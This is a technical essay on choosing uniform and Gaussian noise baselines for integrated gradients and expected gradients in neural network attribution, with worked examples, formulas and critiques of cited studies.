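A network often favours the same label for nearly every noise image. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million noise images to an MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy, which labelled most of them "8". They also gave a million noise images to several ImageNet networks. Out of 1,000 possible labels, GoogLeNet used only one, DenseNet-201 used two and ResNet-152 used 436. The noise for the ImageNet networks had some structure, since they built it from wave-like patterns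 fitted to CIFAR-10 images. They also fed it in at 32 × 32 pixels, although the networks were trained at 224 × 224. The result may therefore not carry over to a uniform base-point at full size. The top label among 1,000 can also have a low probability.

In *What do CNN neurons learn*, Dai (2020) reports that a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 labelled nearly all random noise "bird". The label stayed the same after retraining from different initial weights and with other architectures, so Dai suspects the dataset is the cause. A network trained only on cats and dogs labelled every noise image "cat", and one trained on planes and dogs labelled 99.7% of them "plane".

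The cat-and-dog network has two labels, so the winning one has a probability of at least 0.5, and f(x′) for "cat" is at least 0.5 on each of those noise images. By completeness, the attributions for a photograph of a cat then add up to at most 0.5, even if the network is certain of its answer. For a photograph of a dog, f(x′) is the probability of "dog", which is at most 0.5 and may be close to zero, so the same noise image can be a poor base-point for "cat" and a good one for "dog".

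However, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each label in the training data, or 10% per label if ten labels are equally common. They observed the drift on eight datasets, and also when they made test images steadily noisier. A network that behaves this way on static would give every label a low, balanced score, which is about as neutral as a classifier's output can be.

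Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so the biases largely determine the output. Dai rejected a similar explanation for the "bird" result because "bird" did not have the highest bias in the final layer and the noise's contribution was not small. The two findings can both be true, since Kang and colleagues add up the constants from several layers and describe a tendency with exceptions, such as adversarial inputs. But the tendency is not reliable enough to predict what one network will output for one image of static.

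The uniform base-point is even less reliable for networks that predict an unbounded number instead of a label. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts the drift for networks with high-dimensional inputs, and notes that a softmax output is bounded anyway. But it expects predictions to diverge as inputs move away from the training data if the output is unbounded and the network has no normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within bounds. In such a network, f(x′) could be far from any value in the training data, and the attributions would then explain a difference that has little to do with the prediction.

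Goh and colleagues say that uniform noise, like black, scores near zero. For their ImageNet classifiers, this is usually a safe assumption about both. It is not safe for a network with two or ten labels, and even with 1,000 the label being explained could be the one that scores high on noise. The user therefore has to compute f(x′) for that label on each draw. The user can discard high-scoring draws, but the rest no longer follow the uniform distribution. In the two-pixel detector, for example, this would remove the draws with a dark x₁ and a bright x₂, the combination that the detector responds to.

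### Is noise more meaningful than black?

Goh and colleagues argue that explanations from uniform noise are "no more meaningful than the zero baseline", because noise is also an outlier that the network has never seen. They are right that noise is an outlier, but black has no clear advantage here. *In or Out?* (2023) proposes sets of 400 simple synthetic images as tests that any good detector of off-distribution images should pass. One set consists of black images, so black is also off-distribution by that standard, although some detectors that mostly recognise single-colour images as off-distribution fail completely on black ones. Neither paper measures whether black or noise distorts the gradients more.

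But a base-point can mislead in ways other than being an outlier. A black base-point fails in the same place every time, and neither more steps nor a second run would reveal the error. With noise, different pixels lose credit in each draw. A second seed shows which parts of the map depend on the draw, and averaging over many draws can reduce that dependence.

This advantage requires more than one draw. With a single draw, a reader cannot tell whether a faint pixel is unimportant to the network or was just close to its random value. In the two-pixel detector, the dark pixel's share was 0.016 from one draw and 0.495 from another. Goh and colleagues' verdict is therefore reasonable for a single draw, although the random distances are a stronger reason for it than the one they give.

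## The Gaussian base-point

A Gaussian base-point, x′ = x + σv, is the photograph x with Gaussian noise added, unlike a uniform base-point, which contains nothing of the photograph. Most of the Gaussian base-point's advantages and drawbacks depend on σ, the strength of the noise.

### Three meanings of the name

Researchers use the name "Gaussian" for three different constructions, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

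*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* defines the Gaussian base-point as noise centred on the input. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the same definition.

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026), the Gaussian base-point is noise with the mean and variance of the training data. This noise does not depend on the input, so it is more like the uniform base-point than like a noisy copy of the input.

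The name can also refer to a Gaussian blur, which involves no randomness. The score of 0.304 in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* comes from a blurred copy of this kind, so it is not evidence about noise. *IDGI* (2023) describes a variant, Blur Integrated Gradients, that blurs the input step by step, so that the whole path consists of blurred images.

Simpson and colleagues mix two of these meanings. They write that "a Gaussian filter is applied to the input", which usually means a blur, but their formula adds noise. The formula is probably the better guide to what they computed, since they took their code from the 2020 article on baselines, which treats blur and Gaussian noise as separate base-points.

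Blurring removes fine detail and noise adds it, so as σ grows, a blurred photograph tends towards a single colour and a noisy one towards static. In the two-pixel edge detector, completely blurring the input (0, 1) gives the grey image (0.5, 0.5). With this base-point, each pixel gets a share of 3/8, whereas with a noisy base-point the shares change with each draw.

For a blur, σ is a width in pixels, while for noise it is an amount of brightness. The 2020 article uses σ = 20 for its blur and σ = 1 for its noise, so the two values are not comparable. From here on, "Gaussian base-point" means noise centred on the input unless stated otherwise.

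### The case for starting near the input

Black and uniform noise are both unlike anything in the training data. A Gaussian base-point with a modest σ is still recognisably a photograph, and so is every point on the path from it. Substituting x′ = x + σv into the formula for the path gives

x′ + α(x − x′) = x + (1 − α)σv

The photograph keeps its full contrast along the whole path, and only the noise fades. With σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 26 brightness levels out of 255 at the start of the path and half that at the midpoint.

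A Gaussian base-point also has no fixed colour that the attributions would miss. The difference between input and base-point is −σvᵢ, which has an average size of about 0.8σ whether the pixel is dark red or pale blue, as long as the pixel is not close to the end of the range. A uniform base-point treats colours less evenly, because on average it lies twice as far from black as from mid-grey. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* uses noise because a black base-point would give a dark lesion no attribution.

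Multiplying by −σvᵢ has another advantage over multiplying by the photograph itself, as happens with a black base-point. Because −σvᵢ is pure noise, any outline of the object in the map comes from the gradients.

The Gaussian base-point passes the constant-shift test too, because the noisy copy shifts with the input, provided that the valid range does as well.

### Clipping and redrawing

A noisy value can fall outside the valid range. Two common fixes are clipping, which moves the value to the nearest end of the range, and redrawing, which draws again until a value fits. Programmers may call either one truncating, but they produce different base-points.

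On a scale from 0 to 1 with σ = 1, a mid-grey pixel of brightness 0.5 leaves the range whenever |v| exceeds 0.5, which happens about 62% of the time. Clipping then sets about 31% of mid-grey values to 0 and another 31% to 1. As σ grows further, nearly every value becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a clipped colour image turns into a random scatter of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow.

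As σ grows, redrawing instead gives a distribution that approaches uniform, because the part of the bell curve within the range becomes almost flat. For the mid-grey pixel at σ = 1, the density at the ends of the range is already 88% of the density in the middle.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes its Gaussian base-point as truncated to the valid range and says that it approaches the uniform base-point as σ goes to infinity. Simpson and colleagues repeat the claim. It is true if out-of-range values are redrawn but false if they are clipped, so the article's description fits redrawing. A histogram of one base-point at a large σ shows which method the article's code, or any other implementation, uses, because clipping leaves tall spikes at both ends of the range.

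Clipping also causes blindness. A black pixel has a brightness of 0, so whenever v is negative, which is half the time at every σ, however small, clipping returns the pixel to 0. This is its value in the input, so its attribution is exactly zero. White pixels have the same problem when v is positive. On a typical MNIST digit, about 600 of the 784 pixels are black, and clipping would give about 300 of them zero attribution in any one draw, compared with about three for a uniform base-point.

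The table gives the average distance between a pixel and its base-point value, which scales the pixel's attribution.

| σ | Pixel | Chance of leaving the range | Average distance, clipping | Average distance, redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Black | 50% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | Mid-grey | almost 0% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | Black | 66% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 1 | Mid-grey | 62% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

At σ = 1, clipping favours mid-grey pixels, while redrawing favours black ones. The claim that a Gaussian base-point treats all colours alike therefore holds only for a small σ with redrawing, or for photographs with few very dark or very bright pixels.

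Clipping works badly for the two-pixel edge detector because both of its pixels are at an end of the range. For the input (0, 1), clipping would return both pixels to their original values in a quarter of all draws. The base-point would then equal the input, and both attributions would be zero. In another half of the draws, exactly one pixel would have zero attribution.

The clipping range also has to match the preprocessing. After the usual ImageNet standardisation, clipping to [0, 1] would turn everything darker than average into average grey.

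### Saturation returns

The main drawback of the Gaussian base-point x′ comes from its closeness to the input x, which is also its main attraction. When the two are close, the network's output usually hardly changes between them. By completeness, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is then close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues require a base-point to have a near-zero score and contain no signal. A noisy photograph of a goldfinch meets neither requirement, because it still scores high for "goldfinch" and still shows the bird.

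The formula shows what the attributions become. For a small σ, the gradient barely changes along the path, so its average is roughly the gradient at the input:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ −σvᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

This is a random number times the plain gradient, which integrated gradients was supposed to improve on. For a pixel well inside the range, the random number is as likely to be negative as positive, so the same pixel can count for the prediction in one draw and against it in the next. Reducing σ further only shrinks all the attributions in proportion.

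The one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output is flat above x = 1, shows the failure. At x = 2, a Gaussian base-point gives x credit only if the noise moves the base-point below 1. If we ignore limits on the range, this requires v < −2 when σ = 0.5, so x gets exactly zero in 97.7% of draws. Even when σ = 1, x gets zero in 84% of draws.

Real classifiers have flat stretches of this kind. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) traces the raw score of an Inception-v3 network as a photograph emerges from grey. Most of the rise comes in the first third of the path, and the score then stays nearly constant. A path from grey includes that first third, but a path from a Gaussian base-point with a small σ starts close to the photograph, where the network already recognises the object. Adding noise moves an image in a different direction from fading it to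 grey, so the flat region may not extend equally far in both directions, but any classifier that tolerates a little noise should have some flatness.

The problem can occur without saturation, though saturation makes it worse. The two-pixel detector has no flat region around (0, 1), but with σ = 0.1 and redrawing, its average output on the base-point is still 0.85. This leaves an average of only 0.15 to divide between the two pixels. For a draw of (0.1, 0.9), each pixel receives 0.095. Equal shares look reasonable for this detector, but they arise here because both pixels in the draw are the same distance from their input values, and the next draw will have different distances.

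A reader may not notice from the map that the attributions have a small sum. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* draws its maps from absolute values capped at the 99th percentile, and Goh and colleagues rescale theirs in a similar way. After rescaling, attributions that sum to 0.001 can look as bright as attributions that sum to 0.9. The usual check on the number of steps can also miss the problem. The 2020 article suggests judging the error in the total against the size of the output. If the output is 1 and the attributions should sum to 0.01, an error of 0.01 is only 1% of the output but 100% of the quantity being explained. It is better to compute f(x′) first and compare the error with f(x) − f(x′).

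A small total is not an error, because the attributions describe the difference between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, and that difference is small. Somebody who wants to know why a network reacts to noise could use them. But people usually want to know why the network classifies the photograph as a goldfinch, and comparing it with a copy that gets the same classification cannot explain that.

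The other option is to raise σ until f(x′) is low. With redrawing, the base-point then approaches uniform noise and has the same faults, including random gaps in the map, unfamiliar texture and unpredictable outputs. The output may still not fall to zero. For the two-pixel detector, it averages 0.29 at σ = 1 and levels off at 0.25 as σ grows.

An intermediate noise level may be useful, where the network no longer detects the object but the image is not yet pure static. Such a base-point meets the requirement of a near-zero score, but it is unclear what it represents. Many networks fail to detect an object in noise that a person can easily see through. In that case, the score drops because the network is fragile, even though the bird is still in the picture. The attributions then identify the pixels where noise lowered the score, which could differ from the pixels the network used to detect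 the bird.

### SmoothTaylor

Goh and colleagues tested how the noise level affects explanations, though with a method of their own. SmoothTaylor also explains an input from noisy points near it, but without a path. It starts from the first-order Taylor approximation, which estimates the output at x from the output and gradient at a nearby point z:

f(x) ≈ f(z) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∂f(z)/∂xᵢ

Each term of the sum is one feature's share of the difference. Since no single z is obviously right, Goh and colleagues draw R of them by adding Gaussian noise to the input and average the shares:

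SmoothTaylorᵢ(x) = (1/R) × Σᵣ (xᵢ − zᵢ⁽ʳ⁾) × ∂f(z⁽ʳ⁾)/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients from the same noisy point z would average the gradient over the whole line back to x. SmoothTaylor uses only the gradient at z, so it needs one gradient per noisy point. Here z serves as a base-point, and the user still has to select σ, although Goh and colleagues present not having to select a fixed base-point as an advantage of the method.

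The SmoothTaylor paper states that f(z) should be close to f(x), because the Taylor approximation is poor over long distances. The attributions then sum to roughly zero, and the paper claims only that the method "loosely satisfies" completeness. In SmoothTaylor, the small total that counts against the Gaussian base-point is a deliberate trade-off for a ranking of pixels.

Their argument against a very small σ adds to the one from saturation. A ReLU network divides its input space into zones, and within each zone the output is linear and the gradient is constant. In deep networks the gradient varies from zone to zone almost like white noise, which is called gradient shattering. Averaging can remove that noise only if the samples fall in many zones. If σ is tiny, all the samples stay in the same zone as x and have the same gradient, so their average is that same gradient. The size of the zones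 depends on the input, so the best σ should depend on it too.

The experiment used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and two classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. Goh and colleagues ranked square patches of 15 × 15 pixels by attribution, replaced the top 30 one after another with random values, and measured the area under the score curve as the score fell. A smaller area means that the patches ranked highest had more effect on the network's score. The table gives the areas for SmoothTaylor with 100 noisy points.

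| σ | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.001 | 23.60 | 23.14 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 0.7 | 21.39 | 21.37 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

Integrated gradients from a zero base-point scored 23.63 and 22.87. SmoothTaylor did better at intermediate values of σ, but it was about as good or slightly worse at σ = 0.01 and below, and its advantage had gone at σ = 2. The values of σ apply to normalised inputs. If the normalisation was the usual one for ImageNet, σ = 0.5 is about 29 brightness levels out of 255 in the red channel, and σ = 0.01 is less than one level.

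We would expect this pattern if too little and too much noise both do harm. But it is indirect evidence about the Gaussian base-point, because SmoothTaylor leaves out the path and therefore the gradients at lower noise levels. The best σ for integrated gradients could be higher.

At its best, SmoothTaylor only slightly outperformed the alternatives. With 200 points and σ = 0.5, it scored 21.13 and 20.86, against 21.43 and 21.02 for integrated gradients averaged over 20 uniform base-points. It used a fifth as many gradients and produced smoother maps. Goh and colleagues measured roughness by how much neighbouring pixels differ in the map, and on DenseNet121 roughness fell from 1.39 to 1.16. These 2020 results cover two convolutional networks and give little guidance on newer architectures.

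### How researchers choose σ

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses σ = 1, but calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and says a fuller evaluation would compare many values. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* also uses σ = 1. Simpson and colleagues suspect that σ explains why the Gaussian base-point did better than the other common choices on two of their four datasets, but they leave studying its effect to future work.

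The effect of σ = 1 depends on the pixel scale, which the 2020 article does not state alongside it. If pixels run from 0 to 255, noise with σ = 1 is invisible and the attributions are essentially the gradient times random numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, σ equals the whole range, and redrawing makes the base-point almost uniform noise. On standardised ImageNet pixels, σ = 1 corresponds to 58 levels in the red channel. The same setting can produce either of the two failures or something in between, so an experiment that reports only "Gaussian, σ = 1" is hard to interpret.

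Goh and colleagues mainly use σ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which they justify as roughly the size of the average normalised input. This at least ties σ to the scale of the input. They also search for a separate σ for each image, starting from the image's average absolute value and adjusting it for up to 20 rounds.

With 150 noisy points, the search brought the area under the curve down to 19.55 for DenseNet121 and 19.30 for ResNet152, a much larger gain than any fixed σ achieved. Goh and colleagues call the advantage conclusive. However, the search picked σ for each image by minimising the same score they reported, so some improvement was inevitable. When they searched for the smoothest map instead, roughness fell to 0.99 and 0.85, but the areas rose to 22.14 and 22.52, worse than with a fixed σ of 0.5. The search is also slow, because each candidate σ needs 30 patches with 50 random replacements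 each, or 1,500 runs of the network for one image.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) gives a simpler rule for choosing σ in a related method whose path also ends in noise around the input. The rule picks the largest tested σ between 1/256 and 1 for which the network's average output on noisy copies of the image is at least 95% of its output on the clean image. Ten noisy copies are enough to estimate the average. The rule adapts σ to each image and aims to preserve the network's confidence.

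The same rule would be self-defeating for a Gaussian base-point because, by completeness, the attributions would on average sum to no more than 5% of the prediction. To explain the prediction itself, one should instead look for the smallest σ at which the output has fallen close to zero. Some images may have no such σ within the range, and the Gaussian base-point is unsuitable for those images.

### Noise from the training data in an EEG study

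Šarčević and Frid take σ from the data instead of choosing it. They studied a network that detects depression from electroencephalograms (EEG), recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, using data from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The network takes two seconds of recording from 19 electrodes at a time, or 7,600 numbers. It classified 91% of people correctly on average over five rounds of cross-validation. No one was in both the training set and the test set in any round.

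One EEG study computed integrated gradients with 100 steps on 4,000 correctly classified segments, from two base-points. The first was a signal of zeros, which the study describes as the complete absence of signal. The second was Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data in that round. The study argues that this noise keeps the general statistics of EEG but breaks up its patterns over time.

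To compare the results, they averaged the absolute attributions over time, then over people, and ranked the 19 electrodes. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which compares whole rankings, and by the overlap between the top one, three and five electrodes. They report that tau was "consistently high" in all five rounds and conclude that the main patterns were reasonably stable, but they show the agreement only in a graph, without stating values. In the methods section, they describe the alternative to zero as Gaussian noise from the training data, but in the results section they call it "subject-specific local baselines", which would be something else.

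Even if the comparison was with Gaussian noise, high agreement is not very surprising. Šarčević and Frid standardised every channel, so the training data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If they took the noise statistics after that step, the noise was centred on the zero base-point. Averaging over 400 time points and thousands of segments would then remove most of the effect of the random draws. The ranking of 19 averages can stay the same while the maps of individual segments differ greatly, and a doctor looking at one patient would see the individual maps.

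The noise also resembles EEG less in its frequency content than in its mean and variance. Šarčević and Frid filtered the recordings to 0.1–40 hertz. Noise drawn independently at each time point, at 200 samples per second, spreads its power evenly up to 100 hertz, so about 60% of that power is at frequencies the filter removed from the training data.

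## What averaging over many random base-points repairs

Averaging over many random base-points makes an attribution map depend less on any one draw, but it also changes what the attributions measure and, with Gaussian base-points, cancels most of them.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which is integrated gradients averaged over base-points from a distribution D. Computing this directly needs two integrals, one over the base-points and one along each path. Erion and colleagues noticed that the integral along the path is itself an average, over values of α drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The two averages therefore merge into one:

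EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ], with x′ ~ D and α ~ U(0, 1)

To estimate it, draw a base-point, pick one random point on the line from there to the input, compute the gradient at that point and multiply it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Then repeat this k times and average:

EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) × ∂f(x′⁽ʲ⁾ + α⁽ʲ⁾(x − x′⁽ʲ⁾))/∂xᵢ

Each path contributes one gradient. Erion and colleagues use the training data as D, but the formula works for any distribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also uses it with uniform and Gaussian noise.

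Completeness still holds, but relative to the average output over the base-points:

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, show why this matters in banking, where analysts want to know which inputs made this year's forecast of credit losses differ from last year's. Averaging over several plausible reference runs explains how this year's forecast differs from an average reference forecast, not from last year's.

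Averaging does not help if the network gives the wrong kind of output on every noise image. For the cat-and-dog network that labelled them all "cat", E[f(x′)] stays at 0.5 or more however many base-points the user draws.

### Why completeness takes more samples

In a single draw, the attributions add up to the slope of the output at a random point on a random path. This sum varies because the output rises by different amounts on different paths and because the slope changes along each path. When k draws are averaged, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many draws. With m evenly spaced steps along a single path, the error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/m or faster.

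For the two-pixel edge detector f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) · x₂ and the input (0, 1), the attributions from one mid-grey base-point should total 0.75. The usual sum with m steps has an error of 0.25/m, so it takes 34 steps to get within 1% of the total. With uniform base-points the correct total is the same, but the total from one draw has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so it takes about 1,500 draws to get the typical error down to 1%.

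*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports the same slower convergence on ImageNet photographs. It uses 500 samples throughout, and describes the choice between faster convergence and avoiding blindness to a colour as subjective.

If the user wants an average anyway, computing one gradient per path is an efficient way to get it. For the detector's dark pixel, the attribution from a complete path has a standard deviation of about 0.23 over uniform draws. Replacing the complete path with one random gradient raises this only to 0.25. Twenty complete paths of 50 steps, the largest number that Goh and colleagues used, require 1,000 gradients and give a standard error of 0.052. Computing each of those gradients from a different base-point instead reduces the standard error to 0.008.

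Erion and colleagues needed to compute attributions with few gradients because they did so while training a network, to penalise attributions they considered undesirable. Integrated gradients would have added hundreds of gradient computations to every training step, and they cite an earlier attempt that took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training. With expected gradients they could use k = 1, which adds one gradient computation per step, because the errors average out over many training steps. A map of a single photograph isn't averaged over training steps, and they drew 100 samples for their own maps.

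Mei and Lin recommend fixing the random seed, reporting standard errors and checking how far the sum of the attributions is from the expected total. The standard errors are the more useful check for an attribution map, since errors in individual pixels can cancel in the sum.

Goh and colleagues averaged integrated gradients over different numbers of uniform base-points, and their results suggest that averaging mainly helps individual pixels. On DenseNet121, the roughness of the maps fell from 1.62 with one base-point to 1.52 with five and 1.39 with twenty. But the area under the score curve, which measures how well a map identifies the patches that matter to the network, hardly changed, at 21.51, 21.54 and 21.43 on DenseNet121 and 21.05, 20.99 and 21.02 on ResNet152. One likely reason is that the test ranks patches of 15 × 15 pixels by their average absolute attribution. Averaging over 225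 pixels already smooths out most of the random distances, so extra base-points have little left to repair.

### What the average gives for a linear model

More draws bring the map closer to the average, so it matters what the average is. A linear model shows this most clearly. The derivation is our own, but it takes only a few lines. Let

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

The gradient with respect to feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so the attribution from any base-point is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Averaging over D gives

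EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[x′ᵢ])

For a linear model, the average attribution depends only on the mean of the base-point distribution. Uniform draws between 0 and 1 have mean ½, so the result is wᵢ(xᵢ − ½). A single mid-grey base-point gives exactly the same result with one gradient and no random numbers.

In a linear model, averaging over many uniform base-points gives a mid-grey pixel zero credit, whatever its weight. Any one draw usually gives it some credit, but that credit is as likely to be negative as positive, so it cancels over many draws. Averaging therefore stops the method from missing pixels scattered at random over the picture, but makes it miss pixels of one colour, which is the fault that uniform noise was supposed to avoid. Deep networks are not linear, so a mid-grey pixel can keep some credit in them. How much depends on how differently the network responds to base-point values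 above and below the pixel's own.

The result for Gaussian base-points is worse. Their mean is the input, so if nothing restricts the draws to the valid range, E[x′ᵢ] = xᵢ and every feature of a linear model gets an average attribution of zero. Completeness also requires these averages to sum to zero, because a linear model's average output on the noisy copies equals its output on the original.

### Curvature instead of slope

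For a smooth nonlinear model, something does survive the averaging of Gaussian draws, but it is not the slope. Write the base-point as x′ = x + ε, where ε is the noise, with standard deviation σ. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, expand integrated gradients in a Taylor series around the input. To second order, and with the signs changed because they divide up f(x′) − f(x) instead of f(x) − f(x′), it is

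IGᵢ(x) ≈ −εᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ − ½ Σⱼ εᵢεⱼ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The step from here to the average is again our own. The noise averages to zero, so the slope term disappears. The noise in different features is independent, so the terms with j ≠ i disappear as well. Only εᵢ² has a nonzero average, σ², which leaves

EGᵢ(x) ≈ −½σ² × ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The second derivative measures curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For f(x) = x², the average attribution is −σ² at x = 3, where the output rises steeply, at x = −3, where it falls steeply, and at x = 0, where it is flat. The sign is negative because noise in x raises the average of x². A feature gets positive credit where noise in it tends to lower the output. This is real information about the network, but a reader who wants to know which pixels supported "goldfinch" is unlikely to guess that the map shows it.

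Increasing σ does not restore the slope term, because averaging over independent Gaussian noise removes any term with an odd power of some feature, whatever the value of σ. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives the rule for how integrated gradients divides higher-order terms among features. Each feature's share is proportional to its exponent, so a term in x₁²x₂ goes two-thirds to x₁ and one-third to x₂.

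Averaging fixes the randomness of Gaussian base-points but not the saturation problem. The small-σ formula needs second derivatives, which in a ReLU network are undefined at the kinks and zero everywhere else. If all the draws stay in the region around the input where the network is linear, the average attribution is exactly zero. Draws that cross a kink can contribute, though often very little. For example, at x = 2 with σ = 0.5, the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives x an average attribution of only 0.004, compared with 1 from a zero base-point.

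Deng and colleagues view averaging more favourably. They describe Gaussian noise around the input as a common choice of D, and argue that averaging over noise of small variance neutralises the bias towards pixels whose colour is far from the base-point's. Averaging does remove this bias, but by making positive and negative distances cancel, which also cancels the first-order effect of each pixel. Under their own framework, that effect should be attributed to the pixel.

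A map can still look convincing if the user has not drawn enough samples. In the linear model, averaging k draws leaves an attribution of typical size |wᵢ|σ/√k. At k = 500, this is about 4.5% of the size in a single draw. Taking absolute values and rescaling the map to full brightness makes each pixel's brightness roughly proportional to |wᵢ| times a random factor. The map then contains real information about the network, but only because the average has not converged, and more draws would shrink the attributions further.

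### The average for the two-pixel detector

The two-pixel detector is linear in each pixel separately, though not in both together. For such a function, if the pixels of the base-point are independent, the average attribution over random base-points equals the attribution from their mean. Uniform draws therefore give each pixel 3/8, the same as one grey image. Unrestricted Gaussian draws give both pixels zero at every σ, because their mean is the input.

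The table adds clipping and redrawing, the two ways of keeping Gaussian draws in the valid range.

| Base-points | Dark pixel, average | Bright pixel, average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1, unrestricted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1, clipping | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1, redrawing | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.153 |

The range limit alone produces the credit in the last two rows. The dark pixel is at 0, so its base-point value can only be higher, and the bright pixel's can only be lower. The noise therefore no longer averages to zero, and the attribution depends on the slope again.

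Average credit comes back only near the ends of the brightness range. In a linear model with σ = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.2 gets about 2% as much average credit as a black pixel of equal weight if out-of-range values are clipped, and about 7% if they are redrawn. A pixel in the middle of the range gets almost none. The averaged map would mostly show the nearly black and nearly white parts of a photograph, for a reason unrelated to the network.

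A noise level of σ = 0.1 is not unusual. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives 10% to 20% of the pixel range as the usual setting for SmoothGrad, the method that inspired the Gaussian base-point. However, unrestricted draws can give the network brightnesses that no image can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these values as a source of noise in SmoothGrad maps and puts their share at up to 12.62%.

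### The link to SmoothGrad

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that expected gradients with Gaussian base-points looks much like SmoothGrad. The article uses a variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input before averaging:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/k) × Σⱼ (xᵢ + εᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) × ∂f(x + ε⁽ʲ⁾)/∂xᵢ

For expected gradients, the article prints

EGᵢ(x) = (1/k) × Σⱼ εᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ × ∂f(x + (1 − α⁽ʲ⁾)ε⁽ʲ⁾)/∂xᵢ

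SmoothGrad computes gradients at the noisy copies, while expected gradients computes them at random points between those copies and the input. Their multipliers also differ by the input x.

The printed formula for expected gradients has the wrong sign. Since x′ = x + ε, the difference x − x′ is −ε, and the formula should begin with −εᵢ. As printed, it reverses the sign of every attribution, and the total becomes E[f(x′)] − f(x). The symmetry of the noise does not correct this, because the average becomes +½σ² × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² instead of −½σ² × ∂²f/∂xᵢ². The article's maps are not affected, because they show the absolute value of the sum over the colour channels. If the code followed the printed formula, a map that distinguished evidence for and against a label would be reversed, as would a ranking by signed attribution. The article's general formula, for any D, has the correct sign.

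Goh and colleagues make the same sign error when they present SmoothTaylor as a special case of SmoothGrad. They multiply the gradient by ε, although x − z is −ε. Their main formula is correct, and the error would not change their patch rankings, which use absolute values.

Despite the resemblance, the difference between the multipliers matters. In the linear model, the SmoothGrad variant averages to wᵢxᵢ, the same as integrated gradients from a zero base-point, while expected gradients averages to zero. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) finds that original SmoothGrad is roughly the plain gradient plus terms in higher derivatives, so it keeps the slope. The paper presents this as an objection to the view that SmoothGrad works by smoothing the gradient, but the two descriptions are compatible, because averaging over Gaussian noise is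 a form of smoothing and the series is an expansion of the smoothed gradient. The paper also finds that VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, keeps only higher derivatives. In that respect, Gaussian expected gradients is closer to VarGrad than to SmoothGrad.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) shows that its method can also smooth integrated gradients, by adding noise to the input and averaging the resulting maps. If the base-point stays fixed and far from the input, the path stays long, and the attributions do not cancel as they do when the noise is in the base-point.

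*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses the resemblance to suggest why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. Independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The article conjectures that the network then can't rely on one pixel of a correlated group, and that credit spreads more evenly over the object.

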